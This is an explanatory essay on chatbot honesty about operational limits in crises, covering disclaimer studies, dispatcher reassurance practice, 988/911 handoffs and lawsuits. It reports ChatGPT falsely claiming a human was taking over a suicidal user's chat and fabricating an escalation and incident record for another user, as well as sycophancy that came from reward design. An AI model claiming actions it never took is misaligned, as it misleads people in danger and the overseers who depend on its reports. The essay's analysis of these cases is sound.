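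What an assistant says about its operational limits also has to match the product. A chatbot is wrong if it says "I can't alert anyone" to a user who has set up OpenAI's Trusted Contact, or if it says a parent will be alerted when the alert isn't active yet. The model can't get this information from its training, so the company has to provide it in each conversation, including which alerts are working and whether the app has the user's location.

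Users want to know about these means in advance. *Co-design of a single session intervention chatbot for people on waitlists* studied a planned chatbot for people waiting for eating disorder treatment. Psychologists wanted the chatbot to say from the start that it was not a crisis service. People who had experienced eating disorders wanted it to say, also from the start, that it would alert others, such as their doctor, if it found a risk. Both statements are operational, and the second is about something the chatbot *can* do.

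### Have disclaimers disappeared?

The best-known figures on medical disclaimers in AI answers come from *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025). The researchers took 500 medical questions based on common internet searches and asked each one three times to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3 percent for the 2022 model to 0.97 percent for the 2025 models. For answers about medical images, such as mammograms, it fell from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025.

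The starting point is a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which included a disclaimer in 80.7 percent of its answers about mental health but only 13.7 percent of its answers about emergencies.

Sharma and colleagues searched for phrases like "I am an AI" and "I am not qualified to give medical advice", and deliberately didn't count advice to see a doctor. Their figures show that chatbots have nearly stopped describing themselves as unqualified, but don't measure how often chatbots send people to professionals.

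*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 227 real patient questions in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97 percent advised seeing a professional, at least if the symptoms continued or got worse. More urgent cases usually got more urgent advice. All but four of the 160 answers to high-urgency questions plainly told the patient to see someone. These figures measure whether the model made a referral, not whether the rest of the answer was correct.

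The same pattern appears in more recent models. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,055 answers from 41 models asked what they would recommend in 19 mental health cases. An AI judge classified 85 percent of the answers as recommending a professional and 11 percent as stating that the model wasn't a doctor or wasn't qualified. The first figure may be somewhat high, because in a sample checked by human coders, the coders found such a recommendation in 74 percent of answers and the judge found one in 85 percent.

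The models also adapted to who was asking, recommending a professional in 95 percent of answers to patients and caregivers but 66 percent of answers to clinicians, who presumably need the advice less. The "not a doctor" statement depended far more on the company's choices. Twenty-one models included it in fewer than 2 percent of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus included it in 91 percent.

These results can vary greatly with how a study defines a disclaimer. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of questions about back pain, reports health disclaimers in all of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's answers to text questions. Flathers and colleagues found a "not a doctor" statement in at most 2 percent of the same model's answers. The topics differ, but a gap this large probably comes mainly from what each team counted as a disclaimer.

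The three larger studies tested the models through the developers' programming interfaces, so they would have missed any notice that an app displays below the chat. None of them counted how often a reply included the statement that matters most in an emergency, that the model can't send help.

### Do disclaimers change what people do?

*Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021) reports the most encouraging experiment, which is also one of the smallest. In it, 32 people asked simulated voice assistants about medications. Every answer was harmful in the circumstances, such as recommending aspirin to someone who takes a blood thinner. After half of the answers, the assistant added that its information was "not an alternative to medical advice from a doctor". People said they would contact a health professional in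 19 of the 64 cases with this disclaimer and 4 of the 64 without it.

The difference is large, although the participants were only saying what they would do about an imaginary problem. They said they would follow the harmful advice in 54 of the 128 cases.

The experiment also varied whether the assistant repeated the question accurately or garbled it, as speech recognition often did at the time. Participants would have followed the advice 33 times after an accurate repetition and 21 times after a garbled one. The garbling was evidence that something had gone wrong in that particular conversation, whereas the disclaimer would have been the same whatever they had asked. Today's chatbots rarely misunderstand a question so obviously, so their users seldom get this useful warning.

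Some participants liked the disclaimer for a worrying reason. One said that it made the assistant seem more trustworthy because "real companies always have a disclaimer", though another dismissed it as the company protecting itself. Henestrosa and Kimmerle's *"Always Check Important Information!"* (2025) reports a similar increase in trust from disclaimers on AI-written science texts. In one of its three experiments, a basic disclaimer made no difference compared with none, but a disclaimer about the AI's limitations made readers rate the text as *more* credible. Admitting a weakness can evidently make everything else seem more honest.

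A larger experiment outside medicine had a better result. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), about 400 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test, saw an AI's advice, and could then change their answers. Half of the advice was wrong. Of three interventions, only a line telling people to verify the information significantly improved how well they distinguished good advice from bad. But it didn't significantly improve their final scores, and the researchers warn that people may learn to ignore a line they see every time. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, an instruction to stay skeptical and check each piece of advice helped in only one of four experiments.

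In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people to judge 15 short medical chatbot exchanges. The share who would seek a second opinion ranged from about 50 to 89 percent when the answer had a disclaimer, and from about 41 to 88 percent when it didn't. The exchanges differed in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the disclaimer. The highest figure with a disclaimer came from an answer that told a user with heartburn to "just ignore it" on the grounds that heartburn is never dangerous. Most participants thought that advice was wrong, which may well be why they wanted a second opinion.

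Denecke and Gabarron recommend fitting any disclaimer to the symptom and pairing it with advice on what to do. In their example for chest pain, the assistant first says that it could be a heart attack and tells the user to call emergency services, then gives the disclaimer. This is sensible, but the instruction probably provides nearly all of the benefit in an answer like that.

None of these experiments involved people in danger or tested telling people about an operational limit, so the case for saying "I can't send anyone" still rests on reasoning about what a person needs to know. A general disclaimer has little downside and may prompt some people to see a doctor, but a company shouldn't rely on it to make bad advice safe.

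### Should a chatbot keep saying that it is a machine?

The experts disagree most about whether an AI assistant should say what it is. Ursula Whiteside is a clinical psychologist who has had suicidal thoughts herself and runs Now Matters Now, a nonprofit that supports people who have them. In an interview with the psychiatrist Allen Frances, published as *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (Frances, 2025), she says that a chatbot should tell suicidal users every time, "I'm a machine. Real human connection matters." She also helped bring together a group of clinicians, researchers and people with experience of suicidal thoughts that has asked OpenAI and other companies for much the same.

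Whiteside worries that a chatbot comes to feel like a real relationship. People share instructions online for building a "therapist" like the one Sophie Rottenberg talked to, including an order never to refer the user to professionals. When someone tries this, Whiteside wants the chatbot to say that it's a machine, that it can't act as a therapist, and that they should work out together whom the user could talk to.

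Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, think that reminding people they're talking to a chatbot could do harm. Their opinion paper, described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* (2026), responds to laws in states such as New York and California that require regular reminders. They point to several studies in which people with close ties to a chatbot knew it wasn't human and became attached to it anyway.

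They also argue that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip. Confiding in someone makes people feel closer to them, so a reminder that the chatbot isn't human might encourage the attachment it is meant to prevent.

Reminding users that a chatbot isn't human may also hurt them. Some are already sad that their companion isn't a person, and Laestadius says that reminding someone isolated "may backfire by making them feel even more alone". Campos-Castillo fears that, in the most extreme case, a user who hears that the chatbot doesn't exist in this reality may think of leaving this reality to join it. She notes that a young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message.

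The argument about what users already know is convincing. It is consistent with the results of *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025). If a label doesn't make a message less persuasive, repeating it probably won't do much to protect a user from a chatbot that agrees with everything. The argument that reminders cause harm is more speculative, and Laestadius and Campos-Castillo themselves want research on when to send reminders and when to pause them.

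Whiteside's proposal is easier to defend if its main purpose is to point users towards other people, which "real human connection matters" does and "I'm a machine" does not. A lonely user who hears both every few minutes may still take them as a rejection, especially if they have nobody to connect with. Asking "who could you call tonight?" is a better way to point users towards other people, because they have to think of a name.

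A chatbot should always tell the truth when someone sincerely asks whether it is human. It should also say that it's an AI when the user seems to have forgotten, or when it has been playing a character and the user is suddenly in danger. Otherwise, one clear statement near the start is probably enough. Some of the child safety experts interviewed for *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) also wanted chatbots to disclose what they are, and one suggested something like a nutrition label that people see before they begin. Another warned that a badly framed disclosure could harm the user. A label shown beforehand at least doesn't interrupt someone describing their despair.

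### When a chatbot acts like a licensed professional

A company may be barred from offering a service through a chatbot even if the chatbot tells users it's an AI. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy in the state. They may use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks, but they can't let it make therapeutic decisions on its own or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $10,000. The act exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, which leaves some doubt about whether it covers a general chatbot that never calls itself a therapist but talks with a user about depression every night.

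California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, forbids companies from using titles, wording or design features that imply that an AI system holds a health care license or that a licensed person is providing its advice. A chatbot that introduces itself as a psychologist would clearly be a problem, but one that gives the same advice without the title may comply, because the law covers false impressions of a license rather than the quality of the advice.

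In a lawsuit filed in San Francisco in July 2026 over ChatGPT's advice, Scott Winters, a pastor from Florida, accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of negligence and the unauthorized practice of medicine, among other things. According to Hansen, in *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License*, Winters exchanged hundreds of messages with ChatGPT in 2025 about dizziness and changes in his blood pressure. He alleges that it told him to rest in a recliner and said the problem would not be medically urgent until he had had eight to ten episodes. In July of that year, a blood clot in his lung nearly killed him. One of his doctors allegedly blamed the clot on his long immobility.

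ChatGPT at first told him to see a physician. The complaint alleges that it later dropped this advice, suggested specific drugs and encouraged him to ignore friends and relatives who wanted him to get care (EMARKETER, *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*). OpenAI responded that it tells people in its terms of service not to use ChatGPT for diagnosis or treatment, and that newer models are better at recognizing when someone needs professional care.

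The general disclaimer is in the terms of service, where few people would look while feeling dizzy. EMARKETER recommends keeping disclaimers visible throughout health conversations, which would be an improvement. But if the allegations are true, a permanent line saying "this is not medical advice" would have appeared beside a message telling Winters how many more episodes he could safely wait for, and he would have had to decide which to believe. The assistant would have protected him much better by leaving out the false reassurance and asking about the signs of a clot before suggesting rest.

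## What do these services avoid promising, and why do chatbots promise it?

A person who believes help is coming may stop looking for it, so a false reassurance can do more harm than a missing disclaimer. Because dispatchers have to reassure frightened callers all day, their trainers teach them which reassurances are safe.

*Setting the Tone* (Thalman, 2014) describes a course for dispatchers by Michael Spath, who then managed the emergency communication center in Sunnyvale, California. Spath wanted dispatchers to reassure callers more than they did. According to IAED research cited in the article, nearly half of the people who dial 911 doubt that they will automatically get help, which is one reason they shout and demand an ambulance. Spath found that most of these callers calmed down if the dispatcher told them, plainly and more than once, that help was on the way and that the dispatcher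 was already helping. Many dispatchers held back because they feared a supervisor would mark them down for leaving the protocol.

Spath thought the greater risk was saying too much. He warned against telling a caller "Don't worry, he's going to be fine", because the dispatcher can't see the patient. He also warned against "Firefighters will be there in three minutes", because the crew may be delayed by traffic or go to the wrong door. In his third example, a dispatcher tells a parent not to feel guilty, that the baby was under water for only a few minutes and will be OK, which the parent may remember for years if the baby dies.

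Spath instead recommended phrases that are "positive but ambiguous". A dispatcher might tell the caller that the service will do everything possible for the patient, or that an ambulance has left and will arrive as soon as it can. He told dispatchers to have a list of such phrases ready, because people who expect to find the right words during a terrible call usually don't. This is one experienced teacher's advice and no trial has tested it, but the reasoning is sound. With these phrases, a dispatcher can promise effort, which the service largely controls, without promising a result it can't guarantee.

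### Secrecy and good outcomes

Crisis counselors are most tempted to promise secrecy, because someone may agree to talk about suicide only if the counselor first swears not to tell anyone. The 988 Lifeline advises friends and relatives of suicidal people not to be sworn to secrecy, and a counselor has an even stronger reason to refuse. If the risk becomes imminent, the counselor may have to send emergency responders to someone who doesn't want them, and would then break the promise just when the caller feels most betrayed. The counselor can instead say early that the conversation is private unless somebody's life is in danger.

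Triage nurses are more often tempted to promise a good outcome. A caller with a mild stomach ache wants to hear that it's nothing, and it usually is. The nurse can't be sure, but safety-netting lets her send the caller to bed without promising that they will be well in the morning.

### When a promise creates a legal duty

Services also have a legal reason to be careful. Under New York law, a city usually owes no damages for failing to protect someone from a criminal. It owes police protection to the public as a whole, and courts leave it to policymakers to decide how to use a limited number of officers. A promise to a particular person can change this. Titone (1987), in *Cuffy v. City of New York*, lists four conditions for what the law calls a "special relationship":

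1. Through promises or actions, the city took on a duty to act for the person who was injured.
2. Its staff knew that doing nothing could lead to harm.
3. Its staff had some form of direct contact with that person.
4. The person justifiably relied on what the city had undertaken to do.

The fourth condition explains why making a promise can be worse than making none. Titone writes that the unfairness lies in lulling people into "a false sense of security", so that they become less watchful or give up other ways of protecting themselves.

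An earlier case shows how quickly this can happen. On the morning of October 25, 1976, Amalia De Long called 911 from her home in Kenmore, a village next to Buffalo. *De Long v. County of Erie* (Wachtler, 1983) reproduces the whole call, which lasted about 14 seconds. She gave her address as 319 Victoria, said a burglar was trying to break in and asked the police to come right away. The man who took the call answered, "Okay, right away."

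He wrote down 219 instead of 319. He also assumed she was calling from Buffalo, because he knew of a Victoria Avenue there, but she lived on Victoria Boulevard in Kenmore. A minute later, the Buffalo dispatcher sent patrol cars to the wrong street. The officers reported that the house numbers stopped at 195. The dispatcher thought the call was fake and told them to disregard it. At about 9:42, thirteen minutes after her call, neighbors saw De Long run out of her house, bleeding heavily from stab wounds. A neighbor called the Kenmore police, who arrived within a minute. By 9:53 she had no vital signs.

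These facts clearly meet all four conditions, although the court did not list them until later. The call taker promised help, knew about the burglar and spoke to De Long directly. She showed that she relied on him by staying in the house, even though the Kenmore police station was about 1,300 feet away, one of her neighbors was a police captain, and the burglar had not yet reached her. Wachtler concludes that the assurance "only increased the risk to her life". The court upheld a jury's award of $800,000, for which the city and the county were equally responsible.

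The call taker wasn't lying when he made his promise. He marked the call as high priority and evidently expected the police to get there. But he had no right to promise it, because he hadn't checked the address. The center's rules required him to ask for the caller's name, full street address and municipality, and to repeat them back to her. If officers couldn't find an address, the rules required the dispatcher to have someone replay the recording or look for the street in another town. Either step might have sent the police to the right house.

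The Cuffy family had a promise too, but they lost their case. Joseph Cuffy told a police lieutenant in the Bronx that his downstairs tenants had threatened his family, and that he would move his family out that night unless the police made an arrest. The lieutenant told him not to worry and said the police would do something "first thing in the morning". Cuffy went home and told his wife to unpack. The police did nothing, and the following evening the tenants badly injured Eleanor Cuffy and two of her sons. The court accepted that the family had stayed overnight because of the promise. But Eleanor had looked out of the window all day and seen no police car, so by midday she knew, or should have known, that nobody was coming, and one son had never heard about the promise.

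The conditions are still strict. In *Howell v City of New York*, a 2022 New York Court of Appeals case, a woman sued the city after her former boyfriend violated a court order to stay away from her and threw her out of a third-floor window. According to a dissenting judge, officers had assured her on earlier visits that he would not be coming back. The majority ruled against her, partly because she knew on the day of the attack that he was free.

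Under this law, a city that promises nothing will usually owe nothing, so a cautious lawyer might prefer dispatchers to say as little as possible. That would leave callers as frightened as they were before dispatch services gave instructions. The law also protects governments, and a private company can't rely on it in the same way, so the cases don't settle what an AI company owes its users. They do show the danger that people will stop protecting themselves because they think someone else is doing it.

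### What ChatGPT told Zane Shamblin

Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who had recently finished a master's degree in Texas, died by suicide on July 25, 2025. His parents are suing OpenAI. Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera reviewed nearly 70 pages of his messages with ChatGPT from the hours before his death, and excerpts from thousands of earlier pages, for CNN's *‘You’re not rushing. You’re just ready’*.

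In early July, Shamblin wrote about giving himself permission not to want to exist. ChatGPT replied, "i'm letting a human take over from here". It said this person was trained to support him and told him to "hang tight". Shamblin asked whether it could really do that. ChatGPT answered, "nah, man – i can't do that myself", and explained that the message appeared automatically when a conversation got heavy.

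On his last night, he talked to ChatGPT for more than four and a half hours about his plan to kill himself, and CNN found that it mostly responded with affirmation. Near the end, he wrote that he was about to act, and ChatGPT again said that a human would take over, but none did. The lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT doesn't appear to have such a feature. According to the suit, ChatGPT didn't give him a crisis line's number that night until after his next message. It then went back to praising him. One of the family's lawyers thinks it highly unlikely that he had time to call.

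OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings. It added that it had updated ChatGPT's default model in early October to better recognize distress and guide people towards real-world help.

"Hang tight" may be the most dangerous part of the July message. A person who expects a trained human to join the chat has a reason to wait, and less reason to call 988 or wake a friend. Shamblin sensibly questioned the offer and got the truth, so when the same offer came on his last night, he had already been told it was false. Nobody knows what he made of it. A person who learns that one offer of help was false may well take the next one, such as the crisis line's number, less seriously.

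It is also unclear where the message came from. ChatGPT told Shamblin that it was automatic, and CNN describes it as a safety feature. If so, somebody at OpenAI wrote or approved a notice about a service that did not exist. But the July message is in the same casual lower-case style as the rest of the chat, which suggests that the model composed it. In that case, ChatGPT's explanation may also have been made up. The fix depends on the source, because a company can delete a false notice in minutes but has to retrain or restrict a model that makes up its own.

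### What ChatGPT told Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, who runs a small recruiting business in Ontario, Canada, wanted his report to reach a human. In May 2025, he asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Over the next three weeks, he spent more than 300 hours talking to ChatGPT, and it convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the world's payments. He asked it for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He began to recover after he described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which estimated that the chance of it being real was close to zero.

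Brooks then tried to use ChatGPT to warn OpenAI about what had happened. It told him that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". It also said that his words of distress had automatically triggered a critical alert, and that it had triggered the alert manually as well. When he asked it to prove that it was reporting itself, it replied with what looked like an official record, which labelled the conversation a "high-severity incident" and listed the categories of harm under which staff would review it.

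None of this had happened. Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, partly as a safety researcher, later studied the full transcript with Brooks's permission. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Adler found ChatGPT's claims so convincing that he wondered whether the company had added the ability since he left. He had to ask OpenAI, which confirmed that ChatGPT could not do this, so an ordinary user had little chance of working it out.

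Brooks did have a real way to contact OpenAI, but when he emailed its support team, the first replies were mostly generic or misdirected, such as advice on personalization settings. According to the complaint, it took several emails to reach a person, who then admitted "a critical failure in the safeguards". OpenAI told *Fortune* that Brooks's chats were with an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

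When Shamblin and Brooks each asked ChatGPT whether its claim was true, it corrected itself to Shamblin but gave Brooks a more detailed falsehood. Users therefore can't rely on questioning a chatbot to find out what it has done. Eleanor Cuffy could look out of the window for a police car, but Brooks had no way to see whether anyone at OpenAI had opened his file.

Lawyers are already treating such statements as grounds for a claim. McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, lists the false "handoff to a human" among the Shamblin family's allegations. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) describes a vaguer assurance. It alleges that Lines told ChatGPT he had already acted to end his life, and that it replied, "Whatever you need, whenever you're ready, I'm here to support you." Paramedics found him unconscious hours later. If the account is accurate, he needed an ambulance when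 ChatGPT offered him support.

### Why would a model claim powers it lacks?

Researchers know a good deal about how chatbots come to flatter and make things up, but any claim about how far this explains the messages Shamblin and Brooks received is an inference.

Companies first train a model on huge amounts of human writing, which presumably includes many conversations in which a support agent escalates a complaint or a counselor brings in a colleague. An agent who says "I'm escalating this now" usually also escalates the complaint. The model learns when people use that sentence, but it can't escalate anything unless the company builds a way to do so. ChatGPT's reply to Brooks reads like an imitation of an incident report, with a severity level, a list of harms and the next steps. That fits this explanation well but doesn't prove it.

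Companies then train the model further by rewarding replies that people prefer. According to a commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025), models agree with users too readily partly because human writing is full of flattery and training often penalizes unhelpful answers. "I can't report this" looks unhelpful, and a person comparing it with "I've reported this" would need access to the company's systems to know that the second reply was false. If raters see only the words, they may well reward the more comforting answer, and the model will learn to make the claim whether or not it is true.

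OpenAI has admitted that rewards can go wrong in this way. In April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to flatter and agree. In a statement quoted in Brooks's complaint, the company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no specific tests for sycophancy before the release, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. It withdrew the update, but Brooks's conversations took place the following month, so the update can't fully explain them.

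A model also gets no information from most of the product around it. A dispatcher can see on a screen that an ambulance has left, but a chatbot usually has no such display. Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* reports Adler's account that ChatGPT could not trigger a human review and could not check whether an automatic system had flagged the chat. If OpenAI's detectors had flagged it, a confident "nobody will see this" would also have been false.

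Brooks's own wishes probably made things worse. He pleaded for proof that ChatGPT had reported itself, and a model that tends to agree with people is likely to produce it. Stanford HAI's *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them* describes how this tendency combines with a chatbot's tendency to make things up. By the time he asked, Brooks was no longer deluded about mathematics, but ChatGPT was still giving him invented answers that suited his requests.

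Each of these causes needs its own remedy. Developers can write training examples in which the assistant admits that it can't escalate anything. They can have raters or software compare every claimed action with a record of what the system did, and reward only the claims that match. They can also tell the model, in each conversation, which tools it has and whether they have worked. Wilkins reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that Adler's advice to companies includes that they stop misleading users about what AI can do.

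### What the developers' own rules require

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, says the assistant should be forthright about its capabilities and actions, especially when the truth might surprise the user or matter to them. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 says Claude should be honest about what it did and didn't do. It also rules out white lies and deliberately creating false impressions with technically true statements.

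Telling a user "A human is taking over" breaks both sets of rules if there is no human. OpenAI had already published a rule against misleading users when ChatGPT told Brooks that it had filed a report, so publishing the rule was not enough. A model that has no information about a product can be forthright about it only by saying so. "I can't tell whether anyone at OpenAI will read this" would have been an honest answer, and it would have helped Brooks by getting him to his email sooner.

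Newer models can do better. In the CompanionSafe test, GPT-5.6 Luna played a neighbor but kept saying that it wasn't really there. But one good conversation doesn't show how often a model will do this, and the errors in Brooks's case came after weeks of conversation.

This kind of honesty is easier to test than most. OpenAI relied on raters to judge whether a reply to a suicidal person was good, and the raters disagreed with one another, but a system's log shows whether it sent a report. A company could test a model with simulated users who beg it to call someone, file a complaint or stay until morning, in both short and very long conversations. Any claim to have acted that the log doesn't support would count as an error. The same check could run on real conversations and keep a false message that a human is taking over from reaching the user.

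### From false promise to true statement

Most of the promises a chatbot shouldn't make would be fine if someone built the means to keep them. The table shows what each promise would require and what an assistant can say until that exists.

| Promise | What would make it true | What an assistant can say otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| "A human is taking over now." | A counselor has accepted the conversation. | "I can't bring a person into this chat. You can call or text 988 to reach a trained counselor." |
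| "Help is on the way." | A dispatcher has confirmed that a crew is coming. | "I can't send anyone. Call 911 now and tell them where you are." |
| "I've reported this to the safety team." | A reporting tool has confirmed that it sent the report. | "I can't file a report or see whether staff will read this. I can help you write to support." |
| "I'll check on you tomorrow." | The app has scheduled a message. | "I can't contact you first. Who could you ask to call you in the morning?" |
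| "This stays between us." | Nobody else can ever see the chat. | "The company may keep this chat, and its staff may sometimes be able to read it." |
| "I'll always be here." | Nothing could. | "You can write here again, but you also need someone who can be with you." |

The last promise can sound harmless, but a company that can withdraw a chatbot's model overnight should not let the chatbot promise to stay. Brooks's complaint quotes a chatbot message that promised the "same voice, same stillness, always ready". Users run into message limits, apps go down, and companies retire models. The complaint also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling it a mistake to have suddenly withdrawn older models that people depended on.

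The wording on the right also has to change with the product, for instance when a user has set up OpenAI's Trusted Contact.

### Is deliberate vagueness honest enough?

Spath tells dispatchers to be ambiguous on purpose, but Anthropic's constitution says that Claude should generally avoid being deliberately vague, although it may choose what to emphasize and put things kindly. Taken literally, this rule seems to forbid the phrases Spath recommends.

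His two examples are not equally vague, however. "The ambulance is coming and will be there as soon as possible" is honest if an ambulance has left and the dispatcher doesn't know when it will arrive. "Everything possible will be done for him" is harder to defend, because a service with too few ambulances will not do everything possible, and a caller may take the sentence as a hint that the patient will live.

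Even the better phrase, "as soon as possible," is misleading if the dispatcher knows more than it conveys. Suppose the nearest free ambulance is forty minutes away and the caller has a neighbor with a car. The phrase is still true, but the caller may wait when it would be quicker to drive to meet the crew or go straight to the hospital. That would repeat the harm in De Long's case. The dispatcher should tell the caller the likely delay and work out with them what to do about it.

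A useful test is therefore whether the vague phrase hides something the person would act on. By that test, dispatchers can keep most of Spath's list. They have a crew to send, a protocol to follow and very little time. A caller counting chest compressions gains nothing from a discussion of survival rates.

An AI assistant has less excuse for using the same phrases. When a dispatcher says everything possible is being done, the caller pictures a crew with a defibrillator, and there usually is one. No one may be doing anything when an ordinary chatbot says it. The user is likely to assume that an ambulance or a human reviewer is involved, as Brooks did, and the chatbot will have misled them without quite lying.

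Being exact may sound cold. In Spath's experience, frightened people need to hear something positive, and "I don't know" can frighten them further. But an assistant can be firm about the next step while being honest about what it doesn't know. If a user's sister is driving over, it can say, "Your sister said she's on her way. I don't know how long she'll take, so unlock the front door now and call her back to talk until she arrives."

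## How is a person handed over, and can an AI do it?

ChatGPT told Zane Shamblin that a human was taking over, but no human had agreed to do so. Crisis counselors and dispatchers announce handovers every day, but they are supposed to stay with the caller until the next helper is there. Most of their handover rules exist to prevent a gap in which each helper believes the other is looking after the caller.

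Transfers between 911 and 988 are a good example because the two services can do different things. A 911 dispatcher can send an ambulance or the police and can often see where a caller is. A 988 counselor knows how to talk with a suicidal person at length, but usually sees only a phone number. People in distress don't always know which service they need, and some need both.

### From 911 to 988

Suppose a woman calls 911 because she has lost her job and can't stop crying. She isn't hurt and doesn't want an ambulance. The dispatcher first has to decide who should take over. The National Emergency Number Association (NENA, 2025) advises each 911 center to write a simple decision tree or a few safety questions to guide this decision. Its standard suggests the 988 crisis line for people in emotional distress who don't need emergency services, and for people who want to talk to someone while they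 wait for responders.

The dispatcher then tells the woman what 988 is and asks whether she agrees to the transfer. Most of NENA's rules are recommendations, but this one is an absolute requirement.

Next, the dispatcher calls 988 and stays on the line. The Nebraska Public Service Commission's *911-988 Connection Quick Start Guide* says 911 is responsible for the call until a counselor takes it, so if the line drops, the dispatcher calls the woman back. The dispatcher uses a non-public number that skips 988's recorded menu. Centers that already make these transfers have typically waited on hold for two minutes before hanging up on 988 and keeping the caller themselves. Cal OES, California's emergency services office, says the caller should also be told that she can call, text or chat with 988 directly if she is cut off.

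When a counselor answers, the dispatcher explains why the woman called so she doesn't have to start again. NENA also wants the dispatcher to pass on her name, number and location, say whether responders are on their way, and give an incident number, which the counselor may need later because 988 can't look up her location itself. The dispatcher hangs up only after the counselor confirms they have the call.

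A handoff takes a few minutes, but preparing for it takes much longer. Nebraska's guide has ten steps, including writing a policy, checking that the phone system can hold a three-way call, testing the line with 988 and giving dispatchers time to practice. California is less strict and asks for a warm handoff only "when feasible".

### From 988 to 911

When a caller needs an ambulance, a 988 counselor usually keeps talking with them rather than transferring the call, while a supervisor or colleague phones the 911 center. A suicidal person who has just begun to trust the counselor doesn't have to start again with someone else, and the counselor can report any change.

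The supervisor should pass on whatever part of the address the center knows, the person's name and phone number, and a number where 911 can call back. The dispatcher also needs to know why the counselor thinks the risk is imminent, such as a specific plan or something the person has already done. NENA's list includes anything that could affect the responders' safety, and whether the person agrees to 911 being involved. For a web chat, the center may have only an IP address. It passes that on with contact details for the internet provider's legal department, which may be able to trace it.

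Text and chat conversations often can't move between 988's system and 911's. If the risk is imminent, NENA requires the 988 center to contact 911 with the information and 911 to confirm receipt. Without that confirmation, a counselor could keep reassuring someone that an ambulance is coming when nobody has sent one.

NENA accepts something close to a cold referral in one situation, when a caller mentions an unrelated emergency such as chest pain. The counselor can tell the caller to hang up and dial 911, because a direct call gives the dispatcher the location faster than the counselor could. Callers who can't safely hang up and dial should get a warm transfer. An AI assistant that tells a user to call 911 for a medical emergency therefore follows the same advice, but it should also try to make sure the user calls.

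Liability has made some of these services reluctant to work together. Tiffany Russell leads SAMHSA's work on coordination between 988 and the police, 911 and ambulance services. She told Policy Research Associates she hopes that staff who visit each other's workplaces will come to see a transfer as a "shared responsibility" rather than a "handoff of risk". That could affect whether they stay on the line, since a helper who mainly wants to be rid of a risk has little reason to do so.

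### Checking that help arrived

A 988 center's responsibility continues after 911 accepts the information. Under the 988 Lifeline's *Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), a center that asks for emergency responders must confirm that they made contact with the person. It must also confirm contact when it asks for a mobile crisis team (mental health workers who travel to people) if the person didn't agree to the visit or is still at imminent risk. Each center must have a policy on what counselors should do when responders can't find the person. If staff can't confirm contact, they must document their attempts.

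A crisis center must set up a formal relationship with its nearest 911 center, or document its efforts to do so. Without that relationship, a dispatcher may be unwilling to tell a stranger on the phone whether the police found someone.

Most people who contact 988 don't need responders, and a follow-up call serves a similar purpose for them. 988 Lifeline (2023) made these calls a requirement instead of a recommendation. A center must offer two follow-up conversations to anyone who has had recent suicidal thoughts, the first usually within 24 to 72 hours, but the person can decline. If they agree but don't answer a scheduled call, the center should try at least three times, including at least once on a different day.

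During the call, the counselor asks how the person is, reassesses the risk of suicide, updates the safety plan and helps with any services the person hasn't managed to reach. Someone who can't safely wait a day can get an earlier "safety support call".

The man who texted 988 at one in the morning about his separation would qualify for follow-up. Whoever called him could ask whether he did sleep at his brother's house and reach his doctor. But when the rules came out, the 988 Lifeline offered follow-up only by telephone, and it acknowledged that this might appeal less to people who prefer to text. Someone who texted because he couldn't bear to speak may well refuse the call.

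### Getting through to a counselor

A handover depends on a counselor answering. GAO reports that centers answered about 83 percent of calls in July 2022 and about 90 percent in September 2025. The 988 line received 460,264 calls in September 2025, so around 46,000 ended before anyone answered. Not all of these callers gave up waiting, because SAMHSA points out that some change their minds and some connections fail. The answer rate varied by state, from about 57 percent to 100 percent.

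Callers waited 31 to 39 seconds on average throughout the period. Waits for texts and chats varied much more. The average wait for a text reply was 44 seconds in the best month and more than 12 minutes in the worst. For chats, it ranged from 27 seconds to more than 4 minutes. Centers answered about 82 percent of texts and 70 percent of chats in the worst month for each.

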